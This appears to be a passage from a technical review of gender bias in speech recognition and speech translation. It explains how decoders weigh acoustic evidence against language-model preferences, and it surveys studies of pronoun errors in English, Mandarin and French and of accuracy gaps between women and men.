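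The test suite also provides some evidence that a system's earlier output affects its later choices. In one type of passage, a man says "I think you're" followed by an adjective, before the text reveals that the listener is also a man. Some systems treated the two speakers as a man and a woman, and made the adjective feminine. The listener then describes himself with another adjective, and the text identifies him as "he". Systems that had made the first mistake were likely to make this adjective feminine too. Dawkins and colleagues suggest that the systems may have been matching their first choice. But treating the speakers as a man and a woman could have caused both errors directly, and nobody replaced the first adjective with a correct one to see whether the second changed.

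### Longer texts and newer models

The results are better for texts that mainly concern one person. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) collected 640 English texts from 100 writers, mostly in the style of messages, emails and notes. They call these texts long-form, though they average only 66 words. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text, once as journalism and once to make it funnier, and checked whether the rewrite changed the person's gender.

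When the original used "he" or "she" for the person, the models got the gender wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender that followed stereotypes, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", they used the masculine more often than the feminine.

The models also inferred the gender of the writers. One writer complained about a warden who had caught them hunting in a national park, and GPT-4o described the writer as a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. Only the topic suggested that the writer was a man. A long spoken passage could contain the same kind of clue about the speaker's gender, which a speech model could pick up.

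The low error rate in ProText and GPT-4's large drop in the dialogue tests are compatible. A model rewriting English can often copy a pronoun from the original, while one translating into Spanish has to work out the gender of an adjective that had none in English. ProText also mostly avoids texts about more than one person. Kotek and colleagues excluded them because the writers found the instructions confusing, but noticed that models sometimes mixed up the genders of different people when others did appear.

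The models in RUFF date from 2018 to 2023, and later models handle uncommon pronouns much better. In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were more than 95 per cent accurate on nearly all the newer pronouns in short template sentences. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) also reports improvement in larger models, but even the stronger ones replaced some pronouns. Claude 4 often changed a pronoun to match the person's apparent gender, so the association overrode the pronoun in the text.

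These models are now outdated, so their error rates are not a guide to the best systems of late 2026. The rates may be closer to those of speech systems, since some speech LLMs use much smaller text models, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter one in Canary-Qwen.

### When more context helps

A system that uses more of the surrounding text should make fewer gender errors when that text clearly states someone's gender. In *Towards Mitigating Gender Bias in a decoder-based Neural Machine Translation model*, Basta, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2020) tested this for text translation from English into Spanish. They trained one system on single sentences from the European Parliament and another on the same sentences, each joined to the one before it. They then tested both systems on WinoMT, the set of written sentences on which the spoken test set WinoST is based.

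Basta (2022) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing*, that a translation system trained with previous sentences chose the correct gender for 61.0 per cent of the people tested, compared with 56.0 per cent for the ordinary system. The gap in accuracy between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases narrowed from 12.0 to 9.2 points, and general translation quality on parliamentary text improved slightly.

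However, each WinoMT sentence stands alone, and the researchers supplied no previous sentence during this test, so the system cannot have found the person's gender in earlier text. Training on pairs of sentences may have taught the system to use clues within a sentence better, or made it more robust for reasons unrelated to gender. The result shows that training with more context can reduce gender errors, but not whether giving the system more context during translation also reduces them.

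Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, did supply a preceding sentence at test time. They translated sentences about people in various professions from English into German and French, and checked whether the system gave the correct translation a higher probability than the same translation with the other gender. The table shows the percentage correct without and with the preceding sentence.

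| Person described | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in a stereotypically feminine job | 17.3 → 56.0 | 21.3 → 49.3 |
| Woman in a stereotypically masculine job | 18.0 → 40.0 | 8.7 → 30.9 |
| Man in a stereotypically feminine job | 88.7 → 89.3 | 87.3 → 96.7 |
| Man in a stereotypically masculine job | 97.3 → 93.3 | 97.3 → 97.3 |

The ordinary systems had a strong masculine default, and the extra sentence weakened it considerably. But accuracy improved more for women whose jobs were stereotypically feminine. In German, the gap between the two groups of women grew from almost nothing to 16 points. The extra sentence therefore also increased stereotyping, which a single overall accuracy score would not show.

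Gete and Etchegoyhen also tested the effect of preceding sentences that contained no information about the person's gender, in translations of parliamentary text from Basque into Spanish. Adding these sentences lowered accuracy on feminine forms from 10 to 2 per cent and raised accuracy on masculine forms from 90 to 98 per cent. When they instead used equally uninformative sentences from TED talks, the figures were 12 and 88 per cent, close to those without context.

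The sentences to be translated were the same each time, so the change came from the context, probably because of the association between politics and men. The effect may be based on very few examples. Every percentage reported for this test is even, which suggests about fifty sentences for each gender. If so, the fall from 10 to 2 per cent is a difference of four sentences.

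## How the decoder weighs text against sound

A language model may strongly favour "he" after "the surgeon said", but a recogniser also has a recording of the speaker saying one pronoun or the other. The pronoun it writes depends on how it combines the language model's preference with the sound. Classical recognisers combine them using a formula simple enough to work through by hand, and newer systems follow it approximately.

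### From Bayes' rule to a choice between two words

A recogniser looks for the string of words W that is most probable given the sound X. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, breaks that probability into parts:

P(W|X) = P(X|W) × P(W) / P(X)

The acoustic model estimates P(X|W), the probability of the sound if the speaker said W. The language model estimates P(W), the probability of W without any information from the recording. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in a 2007 draft of their textbook, P(X), the probability of the sound itself, is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the candidate with the highest P(X|W) × P(W).

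Lecture slides from Columbia University show why including P(W) helps. "And nothing but the truth" sounds much like "an nuts sing on de roof", but a language model gives the first a probability of about 0.001 and the second about zero.

In practice, developers rarely use the plain product. The acoustic model scores the recording in short slices and treats them as more independent than they are. Neighbouring slices contain much the same information, so the model counts some evidence repeatedly and its scores become too extreme. Developers correct the balance with a language-model weight, λ. Using logarithms, which turn products into sums, the score of a candidate is:

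score(W) = log P(X|W) + λ log P(W)

With λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. A higher λ gives the language model more influence, and λ = 0 switches it off. The best value depends on how extreme the acoustic scores are, so values of λ from different systems are not directly comparable.

Suppose that two candidates differ in a single word: "the surgeon said she was late" and "the surgeon said he was late". Subtracting the second score from the first gives:

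log-odds of "she" over "he" = log [P(X|she) / P(X|he)] + λ log [P(she) / P(he)]

The first term is the acoustic log-ratio, which measures how much better the sound fits "she" than "he". The second is the language model's log-odds multiplied by its weight. The recogniser writes "she" if the total is above zero and "he" if it is below. P(she) and P(he) are the probabilities of the two whole sentences, so later words also affect the total. For example, if the sentence continued with "for her shift", the "she" version would be more probable.

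Suppose the language model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1, which are odds of 9:1. If the language model's weight, λ, is 1, the sound must favour "she" by more than 9:1 for the recogniser to write it. At λ = 0.5, the threshold falls to the square root of 9, or 3:1.

| How far the sound favours "she" | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1000:1 (clear speech) | "she", 111:1 | "she", 333:1 |
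| 5:1 (some noise) | "he", 1.8:1 | "she", 1.7:1 |
| 2:1 (heavy noise) | "he", 4.5:1 | "he", 1.5:1 |
| 1:1 (identical sounds) | "he", 9:1 | "he", 3:1 |

Clear speech easily outweighs the language model's preference, and the choice of λ matters only in the second row. When the sounds are identical, the language model alone determines the output at any λ above zero. "She" and "he" differ in their first consonant, but some gendered pairs sound the same, such as the French *mon ami* (a male friend) and *mon amie* (a female friend), or *je suis arrivé* and *je suis arrivée* ("I have arrived", said by a man and by a woman). A French recogniser must infer the spelling from the context or, in the second pair, from the speaker's voice.

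Picking the likelier word can exaggerate a correct preference here too. Suppose people refer to surgeons as "he" nine times out of ten, and noise leaves the sound favouring one pronoun over the other by only 2:1. At λ = 1, a recogniser would write "he" every time. It would be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with two thirds for a recogniser that used only the sound. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would therefore prefer it, even though it would get every "she" wrong.

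### Adding an external language model

An end-to-end recogniser estimates P(W|X) directly and has no separate acoustic score. The usual way to add an external language model is shallow fusion, which adds the two models' scores while the system is decoding:

score(W) = log P(W|X) + λ log P_ext(W)

In shallow fusion, the system adds a weighted score from an external language model to the recognizer's own score for each token as it extends partial transcripts in beam search. If the external model scores "he" much higher than "she", the search can discard the "she" version before it reaches the end of the sentence. The formula resembles the classical one, but it starts from P(W|X), the probability of the words given the audio, instead of P(X|W), the probability of the audio given the words. In *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020) point out that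 shallow fusion has "no claim to direct interpretability according to probability theory".

Developers choose λ, the weight on text, by trying several values on a set of recordings and keeping the one with the fewest errors. McDermott and colleagues trained a recogniser on YouTube videos and added a language model trained on transcripts of voice searches. This lowered the word error rate on voice searches from 17.5 to 14.5 per cent. In one series of tuning runs, the error rate fell from 15.84 per cent at λ = 0.15 to 14.83 per cent at λ = 0.25, then rose to 16.81 per cent at λ = 0.45. Unclear gendered pronouns are a very small share of all words, so the λ with the lowest error rate could be one at which the system often writes "he" for an unclear "she".

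Rescoring applies the external model after a first round of decoding. NVIDIA's *ASR Language Modeling and Customization*, the documentation for a speech toolkit, describes the usual procedure. Beam search produces a fixed number of candidate transcripts, a neural language model scores each one, and the toolkit reranks the candidates using both these scores and the original ones. Because the language model scores complete transcripts, it can use words that come after the pronoun. However, rescoring can only choose among these candidates. It can replace a correct "she" with "he" if both versions are on the list, but it cannot restore a "she" that the first round dropped.

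A recogniser's list of candidates often includes a better transcript than its first choice. In *Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer (HAT)*, Variani, Rybach and colleagues (2020) tested a recogniser on voice queries to Google. Its first choices had a word error rate of 6.6 per cent. Someone who knew the correct words could have reduced the rate to 1.5 per cent by picking the best of the top ten candidates each time. Rescoring with a second language model reduced it to 6.0 per cent.

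### Counting the same expectation twice

Shallow fusion starts from P(W|X), which already includes the expectations the system learned from its training transcripts. By Bayes' rule, P(W|X) is proportional to P(X|W) × P_int(W), where P_int is the internal language model. With an external model added, the choice between the two pronouns becomes:

odds of "she" over "he" = acoustic ratio × internal odds × (external odds)^λ

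Suppose the internal model favours "he" by 4:1. The external model favours "he" by 9:1, but its weight of 0.5 reduces this to 3:1. Together they favour "he" by 12:1, so the decoder outputs "she" only if the sound favours "she" by more than 12:1. If the developers removed the internal model's contribution, the sound would only have to favour "she" by more than 3:1. A recording that favoured "she" by 10:1 would therefore produce "he" with the internal model's contribution and "she" without it.

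Multiplying the odds in this way would be reasonable if the two models had independent evidence about the speaker's words. But both preferences may come from the same pattern, that writers and speakers mention male surgeons more often, and the system then counts that pattern twice. To avoid this, developers can subtract an estimate of the internal model's score, with a weight μ of its own:

score(W) = log P(W|X) − μ log P_int(W) + λ log P_ext(W)

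Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this at Microsoft with two recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech (*Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, 2020). One was an encoder-decoder and the other was a transducer, an end-to-end design in which one network processes the sound, another processes the text written so far, and a small third network combines their outputs.

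Without subtraction, the best values of λ were low, between 0.02 and 0.19. Subtraction raised the best λ in seven of eight comparisons. For the transducer on clearly read audiobooks, it rose from 0.12 to 0.30, and the word error rate fell from 7.53 to 6.36 per cent. Double counting would produce this pattern, since a system that already strongly favours likely word sequences benefits less from a second set of text probabilities.

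The tuned values of μ ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so the system kept at least 80 per cent of the estimated internal log-odds. At μ = 0.20, internal odds of 4:1 would shrink only to about 3:1. Developers who subtract the internal model to improve accuracy may therefore leave most of a gender preference in place.

### Estimating the internal language model

The exact internal language model is the average of the system's predictions over every possible recording, weighted by each recording's probability. Nobody can calculate this average, so researchers estimate it by replacing the encoder's output with an uninformative input and noting the probabilities the decoder gives.

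One method replaces the encoder's output with zeros. Variani and colleagues proposed it for their own type of transducer and proved that it works under certain conditions, mainly that the system's score for each word is roughly the sum of one part that depends on the sound and another that depends on the text so far. The formula for "she" and "he" has the same structure, with an acoustic term and a language-model term. In their system, the network that combined sound and text was close to additive for most of the values it received in testing.

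The proof also requires the sound's contribution, summed over all recordings, to be the same for every word, which may not be true. For instance, an encoder's output might slightly raise the score of "he" in every recording. This constant increase acts like an expectation about text, but replacing the output with zeros removes it, so the estimate would understate the preference for "he".

Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*. At every step, they instead gave the decoder the encoder's output averaged over all the training data, which preserves any constant influence that output has on the decoder. They also tried averaging later, after the attention mechanism has selected the relevant parts of the audio.

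On telephone conversations, subtracting the zero-based estimate gave a word error rate of 13.5 per cent, the same as shallow fusion without subtraction. Subtracting the two estimates based on averages gave 13.1 and 13.0 per cent. These estimates also did better on audiobooks and TED talks, and they predicted text better. On the telephone data, they had perplexities of 65 and 39, compared with 114 for the zero-based estimate. A perplexity of 114 is about the uncertainty of a choice among 114 equally likely tokens.

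These results favour averaging for improving transcripts, but they don't show which method more accurately estimates a preference between two gendered words. An average also contains traces of the voices in the training data. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) uses an average to estimate and partly remove the masculine preference of translation systems, and it describes women speakers as underrepresented in their training data. If most of the recordings are of men, the average may resemble a man's voice. The decoder could then favour *diventato* partly because of that voice, and the estimate would attribute the whole preference to text. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a bias comes from text or from sound. It is less of a problem for subtraction, because the exact definition also averages over recordings.

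Conti and colleagues use zeros in their study of speech translation and cite Zeineldeen and colleagues as evidence that this works as well as more complex methods. But with the standard decoder, Zeineldeen and colleagues got worse results from zeros than from either average on every test set. Comparing Conti and colleagues' estimates with the full system's output still gives an idea of how strong the acoustic evidence was. In one of their examples, the internal model gave *diventato* 85 per cent of the probability shared by the two forms, while the full system gave *diventata* 99 per cent. Under the decision rule, this means the sound favoured the feminine by roughly 560:1.

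Both methods give the decoder an input unlike anything it received in training. According to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), an input of zeros is reasonable for speech that resembles the training data, because the system usually centres the encoder's output around zero, but the estimate can become unpredictable for other kinds of speech.

A decoder may also be a poor language model without sound. Meng and colleagues found that their encoder-decoder had a perplexity of 797 with zeros as input, compared with 99 for the transducer and 30 for an ordinary language model trained on the same transcripts. Random guessing would score about 4,000. They concluded that this decoder needs the encoder's help to model language. If so, its preference between "he" and "she" without sound may differ from the preference it contributes when transcribing speech.

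### Why sound and text do not separate cleanly

In an encoder-decoder, the text already written affects which parts of the audio the decoder attends to at each step. Changing an earlier word can therefore change the acoustic evidence for the next one, so the system does not add a fixed language-model preference to a fixed acoustic ratio.

An encoder that can use the whole utterance may also learn which words tend to occur together. For example, it might learn that the sounds of "surgeon" often precede the sounds of "he", and include that information in its output. Running the decoder with zeros in place of the encoder's output would not detect this preference. A gender-neutral result from the decoder alone is therefore weak evidence that the whole system is gender-neutral.

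Some decoders need very little context. Variani and colleagues' system outputs speech sounds, which a pronunciation dictionary and an external language model then turn into words. The word error rate was 6.6 per cent whether the decoder received only the two previous speech sounds or all of them. Two speech sounds are too few to identify a word like "surgeon", so any preference for "he" based on the occupation would have to come mainly from the external model. Costa-jussà and colleagues' distinction between a short-range acoustic part and a long-range language model is fairly accurate for this design.

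The distinction is much less clear in a speech LLM. A researcher can test its text model without audio by giving it "the surgeon said" and comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she". But the complete system processes audio and text together through many layers, and fine-tuning may have changed the text model's preferences. The system also learns during training how much to rely on the sound, rather than using a built-in λ, and that reliance can vary from one recording to the next.

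In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) expected poor audio to make a decoder rely more on the text patterns it had learned, so they compared nine recognisers on damaged recordings. One had no language model, three were versions of Whisper and five were speech LLMs. When the researchers silenced 30 per cent of each recording, in several short stretches, the word error rate rose from 32.1 to 58.9 per cent for the recogniser without a language model and from 4.7 to 33.9 per cent for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a speech LLM.

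When sound was missing, decoders sometimes repeated phrases instead of making plausible guesses. The small version of Whisper added 51,797 words that nobody had said, and 86 per cent of them were repetitions. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B added only 1,353 words, few of them repetitions. Under the decision rule, a decoder without sound acts as a language model that writes the most likely sentence, which describes some systems better than others. Ginjala and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data. They compared accuracy for different groups of speakers and did not test whether the systems replaced "she" with "he".

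### Predictions from the decision rule

The rule is still precise enough to test. A recogniser writes "he" for a spoken "she" when the acoustic ratio in favour of "she" is smaller than the language model's odds for "he" raised to the power λ. Anything that lowers the ratio or raises the weighted odds should therefore cause more of these errors.

Noise should increase the pronoun errors that the language model causes, because it brings the acoustic ratio closer to 1:1. But noise also causes errors on its own, so a rise in wrong pronouns is not enough to show that the language model is responsible. The direction of the errors is more informative. If the language model reflects stereotypes, "she" should become "he" more often in sentences about surgeons, and "he" should become "she" more often in sentences about nurses. If it has a masculine default, "she" should become "he" more often in both.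 Without any influence from text, the errors might still lean one way, because noise can hide one consonant more than another, but the lean should not depend on the occupation. The test also needs moderate noise, because in very poor recordings a system may get stuck in repetitions or omit the pronoun, leaving no gendered word to count.

A higher language-model weight should have the most effect on recordings of middling quality. In the invented example, the language model favours "he" by 9:1, so the sound must favour "she" by more than 3:1 at λ = 0.5, 9:1 at λ = 1 and 81:1 at λ = 2. Clear speech that favours "she" by 1000:1 passes all three thresholds. Changing λ is a useful experiment because the recording and both models stay the same, so any change in the pronouns must come from the weight given to text. This is easy with an external language model, but a speech LLM has no such setting,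 so researchers have to change the audio or the surrounding words.

Even in clean recordings, gender errors should be more common with words that sound alike. A French recogniser should make more of them with *mon ami* and *mon amie*, which are pronounced the same, than with *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"), if the context favours one gender equally strongly in both cases.

Noise should predict gender errors less reliably in translation than in transcription. Even a clearly spoken "she" doesn't help the system choose between *el cirujano* and *la cirujana* if it fails to link the pronoun to the surgeon. The choice then depends on the language model, as it does when two words sound the same.

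## Does context change the words in a transcript?

The decision rule implies that a language model should seldom turn a clearly spoken "she" into "he", because clear audio favours the right word too strongly for the language model to override it. Costa-jussà and colleagues checked English transcripts for such errors using their spoken test set, WinoST. A typical sentence is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". To transcribe it, a recogniser only has to write the pronoun it hears, without working out that "she" refers to the developer.

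The 3,888 sentences contain about 50,500 words and last about six hours, so the average sentence is 13 words long and takes less than six seconds. The researchers also equalised and filtered the recordings.

Costa-jussà and colleagues' recogniser, an encoder-decoder trained on TED talks, scored 74.5 per cent on the whole set. It wrote its transcripts letter by letter, which probably explains why it misspelled 680 professions. When they discarded these misspellings, its accuracy on pronouns was 98.72 per cent, the figure given earlier. They conclude from this that context causes little gender bias in speech recognition.

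The two percentages are hard to reconcile. A score of 74.5 per cent means about 990 errors. Excluding the 680 misspellings leaves about 310 errors, or an accuracy of about 90 per cent. The first score may count errors in professions and the second only errors in pronouns, but the paper lacks the breakdown needed to reproduce the higher percentage.

If the recogniser's accuracy was 98.72 per cent, it wrote the wrong pronoun in only 40 to 50 sentences. The paper doesn't report how many of these had "he" for "she", or how many were anti-stereotypical, although it gives the equivalent comparison for translation. Even if all the errors were in anti-stereotypical sentences, and such sentences made up a little under half of the set, accuracy on them would be only about three points lower than on the rest, compared with a gap of 12.3 points for the same team's translation system in Spanish.

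The recogniser was weak by current standards, with a word error rate of about 24 per cent on TED talks. It still got nearly all the pronouns right, which suggests that they were easy to hear. Its internal language model had learned from transcripts of talks, a tiny amount of text compared with what the LLM in a speech LLM has processed, so the result is a poor guide to how newer systems behave. The result also comes from one voice in clean audio. Because each sentence stands alone, the test could not detect any effect of earlier speech, so it cannot settle claims about long-range context.

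### Pronouns in conversation

People pronounce pronouns less clearly in conversation than when reading aloud, often reducing them to a single unstressed vowel. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined how CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, handled conversational English. They used about five minutes of speech from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with good microphones.

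The system made 1,341 errors, affecting around 10 per cent of the transcripts. Pronouns made up 17.3 per cent of its substitutions and 27.2 per cent of its deletions, more than any other type of word. In 17 cases it replaced one pronoun with another in an otherwise correct passage and changed the grammatical person, as when "both of us" became "both of you". Harrington and colleagues did not count swaps between "he" and "she".

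One example from Harrington and colleagues does involve a gendered word. A speaker broke off and started again: "You can't see- send uh read receipts". The system wrote "You can't see him send uh read receipts". Adding "him" made the sentence grammatical, though "her" or "them" would have done so too. They think the system often produces a grammatical sentence rather than an accurate record of the sounds. One example can't show whether the system defaults to the masculine, but this one shows that a transcript can contain a gendered pronoun that nobody said.

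Expectations about text probably influenced many of the other errors too. In 31.5 per cent of substitutions, the new word sounded little or nothing like the original, probably because the system again preferred a predictable sentence. The system also wrote something for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. They left these passages out of the error counts, although expectations about text should have the most influence where the sound is least clear.

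A wrong pronoun is also easy to miss when checking a transcript. About a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but made sense and sounded similar to the original. In a pilot study by one of the researchers, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrongly transcribed pronouns. The three researchers prepared their reference transcripts by correcting the system's output, and missed several errors in the early rounds. Researchers who prepare references this way with less care could therefore undercount pronoun errors.

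### One syllable for "he" and "she"

Mandarin speakers pronounce "he", "she" and "it" alike, as *tā*. According to *The degendering of the third person pronoun in Mandarin*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the character 他 once stood for all three. In the early twentieth century, reformers introduced 她 for "she" and 它 for "it", probably in imitation of European languages, but they changed only the writing. A recogniser therefore has to choose a gender that the speaker did not pronounce. The speaker's voice doesn't indicate which gender is right, because *tā* refers to somebody else.

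The sounds may not be identical. *A corpus-based investigation of pitch contours of monosyllabic words* (2024) found that in conversational Taiwan Mandarin, the fine detail of a syllable's pitch depends on the word as well as its tone. The paper reasons that words with the same pronunciation but different characters should therefore have slightly different pitch patterns, and it estimates a separate pattern for each of four characters pronounced *tā*. If such differences are real and consistent, a recogniser could in principle learn them. Otherwise the acoustic ratio is 1:1, and the choice depends entirely on the surrounding words.

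*Modeling Homophone Noise for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes mistakes with these pronouns as common in Chinese speech recognition. In one example, a recogniser wrote 他 instead of 它 in a request to "spell it", and two text translation systems produced "Please spell him". The paper's own system identified characters that were probably wrong, replaced them with their pronunciation before translating, and produced "Please spell it". In a cascade, a wrong character can therefore add a man to the translation of a sentence that mentioned nobody, though a translation system that detects the doubtful character can sometimes recover the meaning.

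Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ASR-EC Benchmark*, tested whether large language models could correct the output of two Chinese speech recognisers. Without further training, text-only models made the transcripts worse, because they also changed sentences that were already correct. On one test set, the character error rate rose from 12.42 per cent to 24.13 with one model and 33.05 with another. These models are now old, but Wei and colleagues also found that no model can correct errors in pronouns and personal names without context or prior knowledge.

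Their example is a sentence about a girl who is under eighteen and 1.86 metres tall. The recogniser wrote 他 ("he") for her. Nothing in the sentence identifies her as a girl, and her height suggests a boy. A human transcriber who heard only this sentence might well make the same mistake. Earlier sentences would probably have made her gender clear, so the problem here is too little context.

A system may not use extra context well. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested the speech LLM Qwen3-ASR on jokes in which a word sounds like a more common one. The model got 11.61 per cent of the key characters wrong when the two words sounded similar and 16.96 per cent when they sounded identical. Adding information about the context to the prompt reduced the first figure to 9.69 per cent but helped less when the words sounded identical.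 The model tended to choose the more common word. If 他 is more common than 她 in a recogniser's training text, the same tendency would produce a masculine default. However, jokes are an unusually hard test because they depend on an unexpected word.

### Silent endings in French

French spelling has many endings that speakers do not pronounce. *Livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, so a recogniser has to get the grammatical number from another word, such as *les* in *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"). Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, investigated where recognisers find this information. They used 1,000 recordings that five models had all transcribed correctly. Three were versions of Whisper, and two were encoder-only models that use CTC.

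The researchers removed the helpful word, *les*, in two ways and measured how much less confident each model became in the correct spelling. First they silenced *les* in the recording. Then, with Whisper only, they left the recording intact but hid the *les* that the decoder had already written. Silencing the spoken word made the encoder-only models much less confident but had no significant effect on Whisper. Hiding the written word made Whisper much less confident.

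This is more direct evidence about what each part of a speech system does than the argument Costa-jussà and colleagues made from the design of such systems. In Whisper, it was mostly the decoder that related one word to another, and it relied on its own transcript. But the encoder-only models also used context, so removing the language model from a recogniser would not necessarily stop one word from influencing the spelling of another. The contrast was also weaker in larger versions of Whisper, whose encoders carried more information about whether a word was singular or plural.

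Gender agreement may work similarly, though Mohebbi and colleagues studied only number. When transcribing *elle est arrivée* ("she has arrived"), Whisper would probably add the silent final *e* because it had just written *elle*. If it had written *il* by mistake, it would probably leave the *e* out. *Je suis arrivée* ("I have arrived") has no gendered pronoun to indicate the ending.

The experiment used only correct transcripts, so it cannot show how often recognisers get such endings wrong. *Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Systems for Conversational Speech* (2022) reports a small test of another pair that differs in number, *leur* and *leurs* ("their" before a singular and a plural noun; *leur* can also mean "to them"). Of 30 sentences, Apple's Siri got 10 right, confused the two words in 17 and made other errors in three. Human listeners got 25 right. The text evidently contained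 clues that Siri did not use, but a 30-sentence test from 2022 is weak evidence about current recognisers.

None of these Mandarin and French studies compares errors by gender stereotype. A simple experiment would be to record "the surgeon said *tā* was late" and "the nurse said *tā* was late" in Mandarin, and count how often a recogniser writes 他 and 她 in each. If it wrote 他 more often for surgeons, the difference would have to come from the profession, since the pronoun sounds the same in both. Adding an earlier sentence that identifies the surgeon as a woman would then show whether context also corrects the association.

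### Error rates for women and men

Most research on gender in speech recognition measures how accurately systems transcribe women's and men's speech. An overall word error rate (WER) is almost useless for detecting errors in gendered words. If a recogniser got the pronoun wrong in 1.28 per cent of WinoST's sentences, these errors would add only about 0.1 percentage points to its WER, because each sentence has about 13 words.

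Ginjala and colleagues also tested their nine recognisers on about 43,000 undamaged recordings, to see whether stronger language models make recognition less fair. The recordings came mainly from Common Voice and Fair-Speech. In Common Voice, volunteers read a wide variety of sentences. In Fair-Speech, speakers in the United States all read the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain differences in accuracy. The table gives the WER for each gender, in per cent, and the ratio of the higher rate to the lower, where 1 means equal accuracy.

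| Model | Language model | Common Voice: women / men | Ratio | Fair-Speech: women / men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 26.9 / 24.5 | 1.10 | 27.5 / 37.9 | 1.38 |
| Whisper-small | Internal | 18.3 / 17.5 | 1.05 | 8.5 / 15.3 | 1.79 |
| Whisper-medium | Internal | 13.7 / 13.0 | 1.06 | 7.4 / 10.5 | 1.42 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Internal | 11.1 / 11.1 | 1.00 | 6.8 / 9.0 | 1.33 |
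| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | Pretrained LLM | 11.0 / 10.6 | 1.04 | 3.6 / 8.8 | 2.42 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Pretrained LLM | 8.0 / 8.0 | 1.00 | 3.1 / 6.8 | 2.18 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Pretrained LLM | 8.6 / 7.7 | 1.12 | 4.6 / 9.1 | 1.95 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | Pretrained LLM | 10.7 / 10.3 | 1.04 | 7.3 / 11.2 | 1.53 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Pretrained LLM | 11.0 / 10.7 | 1.03 | 6.4 / 10.1 | 1.59 |

On Common Voice, the models were almost equally accurate for women and men. On Fair-Speech, all nine were less accurate for men. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, was also less accurate for men, so a language model cannot be the only cause of the gap.

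Speech LLMs have the highest ratios on Fair-Speech, but these don't necessarily mean that pretrained language models widen the gap, because a ratio also rises when a system makes very few errors for one group. Qwen3-ASR-0.6B had the highest ratio and a difference of 5.2 percentage points, while Wav2Vec2 had a much lower ratio and the largest difference of any system, 10.4 points. Men got far better transcripts from the Qwen model than from Wav2Vec2, and women's transcripts improved even more in relative terms.

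Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts exposed acoustic differences that the varied sentences of Common Voice had hidden. Another possible explanation is that the men and women in Fair-Speech differ in more than gender. All nine models made the most errors for Black speakers. Surprisingly, error rates were also higher for native English speakers than for most others, which the researchers traced to the ethnic make-up of the native speakers. An uneven mix of men and women across ethnic groups could similarly affect the gender figures.

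The researchers tested damaged recordings under 12 conditions: three levels each of noise, echo, inserted silence and deleted sound. They analysed the results by ethnicity and accent but not by gender. With the most sound deleted, the relative gaps between ethnic groups shrank because everyone's transcripts became poor. Inserted silence could widen relative gaps. When silence made up a quarter of a recording's length, the ratio between the worst and best accent groups for Whisper-small rose from 3.2 to 15.

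A decoder can also harm one group in particular when the audio is undamaged. On Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 added 495 words that nobody had said, a rate of 9.62 per cent, compared with 0.96 per cent for American accents. Some additions were long repetitions, but others formed plausible sentences, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". A few very bad transcripts make the estimate uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's WER on this accent runs from 9 to 44 per cent. The smaller Whisper-medium and all five speech LLMs added far fewer words, so these errors do not simply increase with the strength of the language model.

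### Looking for the cause of the gaps

In *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of differences in recognition errors between groups of speakers. They trained a classical recogniser and an end-to-end one on the same Dutch recordings, then examined which speech sounds each got wrong for each group. Pronunciation explained only a fraction of the differences across gender, age and accent.

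Most of the Dutch gender gaps favoured women and girls, even though the training data contained more male speech (230 hours) than female speech (193 hours). When older adults talked to a computer, the end-to-end system's WER was 6.5 points lower for women than for men. When children did, the classical system's WER was significantly lower for boys, by 3.0 points, but the end-to-end system showed almost no difference. The size of a gap can therefore depend on the recogniser's design as well as on the voices.

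Feng and colleagues expected most causes of bias to act through the acoustic model, but noted that a language model can also perform poorly on unusual wording. Their experiment does not separate these effects, because both recognisers used an added language model trained on the same transcripts. Measuring the language model's contribution would require running each recogniser again with it switched off and comparing the gaps.

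In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T for gender gaps in 19 languages. Whether a gap favoured women or men depended on the language, the model and the collection of recordings. On average, both models did better on women in two of the three collections, one of read sentences and one of speeches in the European Parliament. Error rates were often higher for people who identified as neither male nor female than for men, but the researchers treated this result as exploratory because they had only 8 to 86 recordings per language from this group.

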